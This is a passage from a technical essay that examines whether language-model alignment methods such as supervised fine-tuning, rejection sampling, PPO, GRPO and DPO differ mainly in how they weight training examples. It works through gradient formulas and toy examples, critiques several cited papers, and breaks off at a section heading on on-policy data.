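# Do alignment training methods differ mainly in how they weight examples?

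## How the training methods work and what a weight is

A large language model first learns to predict text from the web. At that stage it continues a prompt rather than answering it. Developers then use alignment training to make the model follow instructions, answer in ways that people prefer and decline requests it should decline. Some methods train the model to imitate example answers, some train it on people's choices between two answers, and some reward answers that pass a test. Nearly all of them change the model by the same basic step, which raises or lowers the log-probability of an example response in proportion to a number called the example's weight. How far this shared step explains the differences between the methods is disputed.

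### The policy and a single update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability that it writes one particular response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of that response's tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training changes. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which can be very small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Engineers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For this response, the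 logarithm is about −10.5.

The gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, has one entry for each parameter: the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter rises. A small step along the gradient makes the response more likely. That step, with a step size $\alpha$ known as the learning rate, is a supervised update. Put a number $w$ in front of the gradient and the result is the general form:

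$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The number $w$ is the *weight* of the example. Suppose a toy policy can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Its parameters are three scores, which a softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns into those probabilities. One update on response B, with a deliberately large learning rate of 1, gives the following results.

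| Weight on B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 82% | 6% |

Probabilities must sum to one, so the update on B also changes the probabilities of A and C, although neither was in the training data. In a real network, the update also changes the probabilities of responses to other prompts, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt.

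Giving an example weight zero has the same effect as deleting it, since neither changes the policy. Giving it weight two has the same effect as adding a second copy to the same batch, because the two gradients add. But if the software averages over the batch instead of summing, deleting one example slightly raises the weight of all the others. And if the two copies of B are used in successive updates, the second gradient is computed after the policy has already changed, so in the toy case B ends at 74% instead of 82%. This difference almost disappears at the tiny learning rates used in real training.

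Copies also show why the weight in the formula is only half the story. An example that turns up ten times at weight one pulls as hard, on average, as an example that turns up once at weight ten. If the training procedure draws response $y$ with probability $q(y\mid x)$ and then gives it weight $w(x,y)$, the average update for the prompt is

$$\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

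An example's *effective weight* is $q \cdot w$, where $q$ is how often the procedure draws the example and $w$ is the weight the example gets when drawn. Two procedures with the same effective weights make the same update on average at that point in training, even if their code differs. They may still differ in noise, because drawing an example rarely with a large weight makes training noisier than drawing it often with a small one.

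### Learning from chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of the procedures. People or another model write responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the policy on every response with weight one. The loss is the same as in pretraining. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the main change is that the software masks the prompt, so the policy learns to produce answers and not to predict questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. By 2024, Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, mostly from other models.

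Data filtering happens before the update. A rule, a classifier or a human reader checks each example in the dataset, and the developer discards those that fail. This amounts to giving each example a weight of one if it is kept and zero if it is discarded. Filters can apply to whole prompts as well as to responses, with rather different effects.

In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the policy (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations, by Lambert's account), scores them all with a reward model or a test, and fine-tunes on the best as if they were demonstrations. The rule for choosing the best affects how much weight each prompt gets. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the top response for each prompt gives five training examples, one per prompt. Keeping the top five overall also gives five examples,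 but two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. The fifth prompt therefore gets zero weight under the second rule, even though nobody intended it.

Importance weighting corrects for data that came from the wrong distribution. Suppose one wants an average under distribution $p$ but has samples from $q$. Multiplying each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities repairs the average:

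$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

A response that the wanted distribution produces twice as often as the sampling distribution $q$ gets weight two. Weighting corrects the mismatch exactly only on average, and only for responses to which $q$ gives some probability, because weights can't affect a response that $q$ never produces. A large weight can also let one example dominate a batch, so engineers often cap the weights, which adds a small bias but makes training steadier. Lambert notes that the program that generates responses and the program that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because their numerical precision and hardware code differ. One open codebase corrects for this with weights capped at 2.

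### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual pipeline. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to assign each response a score $r(x,y)$ that accounts for those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

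$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. If the first response scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers it is 73%, and a lead of three points raises this to 95%. Training the reward model minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the model would fit the labels just as well if every score for a prompt were 100 points higher. A reward of +3 therefore does not by itself mean that a response is good.

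In the last phase the policy trains against those scores. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, is a frozen copy of the model from which this phase started. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

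The expected reward looks awkward to differentiate, because the policy itself chooses the responses over which one averages. The way out is the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, or equivalently $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. It takes two lines:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

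This is the policy gradient. It samples a response from the current policy, does a supervised update on it, and multiplies that update by the reward. The KL penalty also acts through the weight. The standard implementation subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward, so a response that has already become much more likely than it was under the reference model gets a smaller weight. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method samples new responses from the policy after every round, so the data change as the policy changes.

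The same identity shows that if every reward equals one, the sum above is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. So a policy that trains on its own unfiltered samples with equal weights does not change on average, and subtracting any constant from all the rewards for a prompt leaves the average update the same. Practitioners routinely subtract a baseline, such as the mean reward for the prompt, and call the remainder the *advantage*. With raw rewards of 10 and 11, both responses get a strong push upwards, and only the small difference between the pushes carries information. Subtracting the mean gives weights of −0.5 and +0.5, which greatly reduces the noise.

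Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early work on human feedback, estimates the baseline with another network and reuses each batch of samples for several updates. By the second update the samples are slightly out of date, so PPO multiplies the advantage by an importance weight, which is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. PPO also uses clipping to limit how far each token's probability can move. If the advantage is positive and the ratio rises above a ceiling, often 1.2, the token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is negative, the same happens when the ratio falls below a matching floor. Clipping is therefore another way of setting a weight to zero. According to Lambert, many teams now take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio stays at one and clipping has no effect.

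Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works the same way but replaces the reward model with a test. A script compares the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or runs unit tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 or 0. Many teams drop the KL penalty because such a test is harder to game than a learned score. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no extra network for the baseline. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, then calculates each response's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero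 and the prompt contributes nothing.

### Learning from preference pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference data and the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but has neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a closed form,

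$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, as it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The troublesome term is the same in both and cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

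$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an *implicit reward*, a score calculated by comparing the policy with the reference model. Training is then ordinary classification on a fixed dataset. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with the same weight on both. Ideally, the reference model generates the pairs, but in practice developers prefer to reuse public datasets of responses from other models. For those datasets, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to get a reference model closer to the data.

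Real recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to build its R1 model. It first fine-tuned on filtered samples from an earlier reinforcement-learning run, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, then used rejection sampling to produce a new fine-tuning set of around 800,000 examples, and then ran reinforcement learning again. Several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model; Kimi K3 has nine such specialists. Comparing two finished models therefore reveals little about any one method. A fair comparison of methods has to hold the data and the grading fixed and change only one thing.

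### The levels at which weights act

"The weight of an example" is ambiguous unless we specify what counts as an example. The smallest unit is the token. Masking the prompt gives its tokens zero weight, and PPO can give each token in a response its own advantage. GRPO normally gives the whole response one weight, which all its tokens share. But token weights can still differ between responses because of how the loss is averaged. If the software averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, each token is weighted by a factor of 1/4 in a four-token response and 1/7 in a seven-token response. The same reward therefore has a larger effect on each token in a shorter response. Lambert describes two alternatives that remove this difference, one dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch and the other by a fixed maximum length.

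Preference methods weight pairs of responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. A prompt with nine responses would otherwise have counted six times as much as a prompt with four, so OpenAI divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Those weights shaped the reward model and affected the policy only through its scores, whereas in DPO a pair's weight affects the policy directly.

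The highest level is the prompt. Developers set prompt weights explicitly when they choose which questions to include and how often. Several teams that train reasoning models first measure how often the starting model solves each problem, and keep those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A method's formula can also weight prompts as a by-product, as it does with the GRPO groups that are all right or all wrong. Two methods can therefore weight responses to the same prompt in the same way but weight the prompts differently. A token's overall weight is the product of its own weight and the weights at every level above it.

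### The question and three answers to it

The average update above depends on three things: who or what writes the responses, which fixes $q$; who or what judges them; and the rule that turns the judgement into the number $w$. The question is which of these accounts for most of the difference in what different methods teach a model.

One view is that the methods differ mainly in how they weight examples. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) supports this view by writing supervised fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO as one gradient formula, in which supervised fine-tuning is the case with an advantage of one. A second view is that who wrote the examples matters more, because a policy changes differently when it trains on its own responses than when it trains on someone else's. A third view is that who judges the examples matters more, because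 a weight can carry no better information than the reward model, test or person it came from.

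## The view that the methods differ mainly in their weights

The central argument for this view is older than language models. A judge, whether a person, a reward model or a unit test, can affect the policy only through the weight on each response's gradient. The writer affects it through how often each response appears, and importance weights can adjust for differences in frequency. So if two methods give every response the same effective weight at every step, they train the same model on average, whoever wrote or judged the responses.

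In 1997 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton showed that a learner can do reinforcement learning by repeatedly fitting its policy to weighted samples. In each round, the learner samples actions, weights each by its reward, and fits the policy to them as though they were demonstrations. If no reward is negative, no round lowers the expected reward. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal applied the idea to robot control in 2007 as reward-weighted regression, passing the rewards through an exponential to keep the weights positive. In 2019 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced advantage-weighted regression, which replaced the reward with the advantage and trained on stored actions from older policies. In all three methods, the learning step is ordinary supervised training, and the rewards affect it only through the weights.

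### One equation for six methods

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, wrote the training of language models in the same way. In the notation used here, their equation is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

Shao and colleagues call $w_t$ the gradient coefficient. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025), which adopts the equation, calls it a token-level weighting factor. A method is then defined by three choices: a data source $\mathcal{D}$, a reward function that evaluates the data, and an algorithm that turns the evaluation into $w_t$. Shao and colleagues list these choices for six methods, as applied to math problems.

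| Method | Who writes the responses | What judges them | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Authors of the dataset | Nothing further | 1 |
| Offline rejection sampling | Starting model | Answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | Starting model, in pairs | Answer check | $+s$ if chosen, $-s$ if rejected |
| Online rejection sampling | Current policy | Answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
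| PPO | Current policy | Reward model | Advantage |
| GRPO | Current policy, in groups | Reward model | Normalised reward plus a KL term |

In supervised fine-tuning, people do all the judging before training starts, by choosing what goes into the dataset. In offline rejection sampling, the fine-tuned starting model answers the questions once, and a rule checks the final answers. The online version weights examples the same way and uses the same check, but the current policy writes the answers, so the data change as the model does.

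In the DPO row, $s$ is the sigmoid of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. (The full gradient also has a constant factor of $\beta$, which Shao and colleagues leave out.) Both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so $s$ is 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without $s$ and found that it could make the model degenerate. This supports the weights view, because the pairs and labels were the same.

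GRPO's weight is the group-normalised reward plus $\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$, calculated for each token. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 in their main run. At that setting, a token's weight falls by 0.02 if the token is twice as likely as under the reference model, and rises by 0.36 if it is a tenth as likely. The PPO and GRPO rows both assume one update per batch of samples, which keeps the importance ratio at one.

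The table is meant to support this view, but weights are only one of its three descriptive columns, and most pairs of methods differ in at least two. The only pair that differs in just one column, offline and online rejection sampling, differs in the writer. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) derives a similar form for agents that act over many turns and also lists three main differences: the situations the agent trains on, the source of the actions it learns to copy, and the weights. The view follows only if differences in the other columns are also counted as differences in weight.

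Suppose a person wrote a solution that the policy would produce once in a thousand attempts. Supervised training gives the solution a weight of one. A reinforcement learner that rewarded this solution with 1,000 and everything else with zero would make the same average update, because it would see the solution a thousandth as often. *InfoSFT* (2026) states the general rule that supervised training, viewed as learning from the policy's own samples, gives the demonstration a hidden reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is larger for less likely demonstrations. A 2025 variant called DFT cancels this factor by multiplying each demonstration's weight by its current probability. *InfoSFT* covers both methods with a single weighting function of that probability.

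The conversion is mathematically exact but unworkable for collecting data, because a 500-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability below $10^{-48}$.

### Eight answers, two of them correct

Some of these methods differ very little, as a single batch shows. A policy answers one math problem eight times and gets it right twice. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the software averages the update over all eight answers. The table gives the weights under four methods. Its last column shows how strongly the batch, with those weights, pushes up the right answer's softmax score in a toy policy that can give only two answers, a right one with probability 25% and a wrong one with probability 75%.

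| Method | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Push on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Rejection sampling | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.86 | −0.29 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, with the raw reward as the weight. Rejection sampling discards the six wrong answers and averages over the two correct ones, so each counts for 1/2 instead of 1/8, which is four times as much. If the software still divides by eight, as in the equation of Shao and colleagues, the weights are 1 and 0, and online rejection sampling is the same as REINFORCE. The leave-one-out method subtracts the mean reward of the other seven answers, which is 1/7 for a correct answer and 2/7 for a wrong one. GRPO's two weights come from the calculation in the previous section.

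All four methods make the right answer more likely. REINFORCE and the leave-one-out method have exactly the same average update over many batches, even though their columns of weights look quite different and only one contains negative numbers. This is because subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer itself changes only the noise in the update. The gap between 0.19 and 0.21 is specific to this batch.

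The other two methods rescale the update by an amount that depends on how many answers were correct. With four correct out of eight, rejection sampling's weight falls from 4 to 2 and GRPO's weights become +1 and −1. Because this factor varies from prompt to prompt, it changes how much easy and hard prompts count, which a later section covers. A factor that was the same for every prompt would hardly matter, since Adam, the optimizer most developers use, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

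### Ratios and clipping as weights

The batch above leaves out the importance ratios and clipping that PPO and its relatives use when they take several updates from the same samples. Lv and colleagues bring these in by writing the gradient as a product of four parts: a mask that is one or zero, a probability in the denominator, an advantage, and the gradient of the policy's probability. They call the denominator the "reference policy", but it is usually not the frozen reference model, so it appears here as $\pi_{\mathrm{den}}$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the product is a weight times the familiar gradient of the log-probability:

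$$\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{den}}}\cdot\hat A\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{den}}}\cdot\hat A}_{\text{weight}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

For supervised fine-tuning, the denominator is the current policy, so the ratio and the weight are both one. For PPO, the denominator is the policy that produced the samples. For example, a token from one of the two correct answers above has an advantage of 1.73. If its probability was 0.50 when it was sampled and is 0.55 after an update or two, the ratio is 1.1 and the weight has grown to 1.90. If its probability reaches 0.65, the ratio is 1.3, which exceeds the usual ceiling of 1.2, so the mask sets the weight to zero. If a token from a wrong answer, with an advantage of −0.58, also rises from 0.50 to 0.65, it keeps a weight of −0.75, because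 clipping only stops a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction, and this one was meant to fall.

Quite a few named algorithms change one part of this product. DAPO moves the clipping threshold. CISPO uses a finer rule for which tokens to drop. GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, scaled by the response's length. Dr. GRPO stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. LUFFY, which mixes demonstrations into reinforcement learning, sets the ratio's denominator to one for demonstrations, so a demonstrated token's weight shrinks along with its probability.

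DPO is missing from Lv and colleagues' table, but Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, cover a version of it in which the chosen response is an expert demonstration and the rejected one is a fresh sample from the policy. Its gradient splits into a supervised term on the demonstration, with a positive weight, and a REINFORCE term on the sample, with a negative reward of the same size. They replaced the REINFORCE term with GRPO, which made the gradients easier to balance against the rest of their training. There would be no reason to expect this replacement to work if the methods were different in kind.

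Lv and colleagues go further and derive their formula from what they call a common objective, the expected reward minus $\mu$ times the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy. Its gradient is a policy-gradient term plus $\mu$ times a supervised term. The objective is less unified than its name suggests, because the best policy depends on $\mu$ wherever the demonstrations and the rewards favor different responses. It ranges from pure reinforcement learning when $\mu$ is zero to pure imitation when $\mu$ is very large. Lv and colleagues also grant that neither of the usual ways of handling demonstrations is fully justified in theory, because both would need data that cover every possible response.

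They use the formula to justify an algorithm that switches between two losses. For each problem, the policy makes eight attempts. If any attempt is correct, the policy trains on its attempts by reinforcement learning; if all eight fail, it trains on a demonstration instead. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the algorithm reached an average of 52.7% on six math benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 43.1% for GRPO and 46.5% for one followed by the other. The switch can be written as giving one loss a weight of one and the other a weight of zero. But the two losses also use responses from different writers, so the gain could just as well come from giving the policy an expert's answer when it has no correct one of its own.

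### Where training with a KL penalty ends up

So far the comparison has been step by step. There is also a result about the end point, and it is the best theoretical support that the weights view has. For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

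The denominator on the right is the reference model with each response multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Its entries do not sum to one, so let $Z$ be their sum and define $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective becomes

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The formula gives these probabilities for the toy policy from the previous section, whose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

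| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum with $\beta=1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Optimum with $\beta=0.5$ | 7% | 27% | 66% |

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore a reweighted copy of the reference model it starts from. Supervised training can target the same policy by sampling responses from the reference model, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and fitting the policy to the weighted samples. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough policy, both procedures end at $\pi^*$, though they may take different routes. With limited samples, they may not both reach it. For example, a response with a very high reward and a reference probability of one in a billion belongs in $\pi^*$ but will probably never be sampled.

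DPO, as the previous section showed, follows from the same formula. Write $\delta_\pi$ for the lead of the chosen response over the rejected one in log-probability, $\log\pi(y^+)-\log\pi(y^-)$, and $\Delta r$ for its lead in reward. For a pair of responses, the formula then becomes

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta r=\beta\,(\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

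DPO fits $\sigma(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ to the labels, where $\delta_\theta$ is the lead under the policy being trained. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt can put any reward function into the form of an implicit reward without changing the optimal policy.

### Whether the equivalence depends on a hidden condition

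Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this derivation depends on an unstated assumption that the optimal policy under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), $\pi^*$, gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one ($\delta_{\pi^*}>0$). The assumption fails when the reference model favours the rejected response so strongly that the KL penalty outweighs the reward and $\pi^*$ keeps the reference model's ranking. In such cases, they claim, DPO and RLHF optimise fundamentally different objectives.

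The derivation does not need the assumption, because every step holds for either sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. The condition fails, for example, when the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 5% and the rejected one 50%, so that $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −2.3, and $\Delta r$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The RLHF optimum then has a lead of −1.3, which still makes the rejected response almost four times as likely as the chosen one. Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer the better response 73% of the time. DPO's average loss on their labels is lowest when $\sigma(\delta_\theta+2.3)$ equals 0.73, which happens at $\delta_\theta=-1.3$. Both methods therefore arrive at the same policy, including its wrong ranking of the two responses.

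Yang and colleagues concede most of this in their appendices. They write that the substitution holds whatever the sign, and that RLHF also ends up preferring the rejected response when the condition fails. During another proof, they also state that DPO's optimum is $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, the same as RLHF's. *RE-PO* (2025) separately uses DPO's loss for both orders of a pair to recover the Bradley–Terry probability exactly, with no condition on the reference model.

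The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues take the RLHF optimum, nudge it towards the chosen response, and observe that the DPO loss falls. But they count the pair in one order only, as if no labeller ever preferred the other response. Under that assumption, the nudge lowers the loss whether or not the condition holds, so the argument would prove that DPO and RLHF never agree, which contradicts the other half of their theorem. When the 27% of labels that favour the other response are included, the nudge raises the loss.

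Preference datasets often label each pair of responses only once. With a single label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so unchecked training would push the gap towards infinity. This problem can occur just as easily with a good reference model as with a bad one. A reward model trained on the same labels has the same tendency because it minimises the same kind of loss.

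Yang and colleagues also found that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta=0.1$. For the reasons above, I don't think this is the rate at which DPO and RLHF disagree, and it may not even measure bad preferences. The reward term averaged 0.20, while $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7. Total log-probability falls with every token, so much of that spread probably reflects which response was longer.

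Yang and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to the weights question than to the equivalence. They propose a modified loss, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts a margin inside DPO's sigmoid. The margin affects the gradient only by raising the weight on each pair, most of all where the reference model assigns both responses low probability. They made a reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. With GPT-4.1 as judge and a correction for length, the win rate against a baseline was 17.2% for the DPO model and 27.6% for the CPO model. Both runs used the same pairs, labels and reference model, so changing the weights alone made a difference of ten points. With the ordinary reference model and an earlier judge, the difference was only 1.5 points. Both differences may slightly overstate CPO's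 advantage, because Yang and colleagues used the margin strength that scored best of seven on this same benchmark.

### DeepSeekMath's comparison

Shao and colleagues also tested their equation. They took a 1.3-billion-parameter model already instruction-tuned on math, trained it further with several of the methods, and plotted its accuracy on two math benchmarks. Offline and online rejection sampling did about equally well early on, but the online version was clearly more accurate later. They attribute this to the current policy at first resembling the starting model, which makes the two kinds of data nearly identical until the policy moves away. Both versions used the same weights and answer check, so this result is evidence that it matters which model writes the examples, which the next section discusses.

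GRPO then beat online rejection sampling. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the weights. Rejection sampling reinforces every correct answer equally and never penalises a wrong one, whereas GRPO uses positive and negative weights of varying size. A version of GRPO that scored each reasoning step did better still, which they attribute to finer-grained weights.

The comparison changed the source of the reward along with the weights, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights. Rejection sampling used the answer check, and GRPO used a reward model. This difference could have favored either method. The reward model learned from labels that the answer check had produced, so it could only be less reliable than the check at judging whether an answer is correct, yet GRPO still did better. But a reward model also gives graded scores, so it may rate a sound solution above one that reached the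 right number by luck, which a pass-or-fail check cannot do. The step-by-step version used yet another source of reward. A cleaner design would have run GRPO on the same samples with the answer check's ones and zeros as rewards.

### Whether the claim is empty

A sceptic can accept every equation so far and reply that they prove nothing. Take any loss $L$ that depends on the model through the probabilities of its responses. By the chain rule, its gradient for a prompt is

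$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_y \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The derivative in front is a weight whatever the loss is, so a newly invented method will fit the equation just as the existing six do. Their fit is therefore not a discovery about those six methods. Folding the writer and the judge into the weight makes the claim even less informative. If an importance ratio can represent any change of writer, and the reward can represent any change of judge, then "the methods differ in their effective weights" is true by construction.

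I think the sceptic is right about the bare equation. The claim is substantive only under two restrictions. First, the weight must be a simple function of a few numbers, such as the reward, the mean and spread of the group's rewards, and the response's probability under the policy and the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, GRPO and DPO all meet this restriction. PPO may not, because its advantage comes partly from a trained network, and a weight that takes a neural network to compute is not a simple rule. Second, the responses and their judgements must stay fixed while the rule changes. Otherwise the weight can include a reward model, which can be as complicated as the policy.

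Under those restrictions, the view makes two testable predictions. Changing the weighting rule on the same judged responses should change the trained model a good deal, and changing the model that writes the responses under the same rule should change it less. DPO and CPO with the spoiled reference model are one case that supports the first prediction. DeepSeekMath's offline and online runs are evidence against the second.

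*LaViDa-R1* (2026) is a less favourable case. It trains a diffusion model that handles both text and images, and writes GRPO, online DPO, supervised training and self-distillation (training on the best of the model's own samples) as weighted policy gradients. One experiment varies the mix of GRPO and self-distillation by changing only the weight on each loss. On an image-editing benchmark where GPT-4o scores 4.20, the model scored 3.81 before this stage, 3.86 after pure GRPO, 3.90 after an even mixture and 3.84 after pure self-distillation. The gain therefore ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 points depending on the mix. That difference is large relative to the gain, but small enough in absolute terms to be chance.

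## The view that it matters more who wrote the examples

DeepSeekMath's rejection sampling worked better when the current policy wrote the answers. If the writer matters most, this result is typical, and reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly because it trains on *on-policy data*, which are responses sampled from the current policy. *Off-policy data* come from an older version of the policy, another model or people.

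Most of the evidence concerns what a model loses in training. Training a neural network on a new task often damages abilities it already had, which researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. A chatbot fine-tuned on arithmetic may get worse at following instructions, or start complying with requests it used to refuse.

### Why a policy's own answers keep it close

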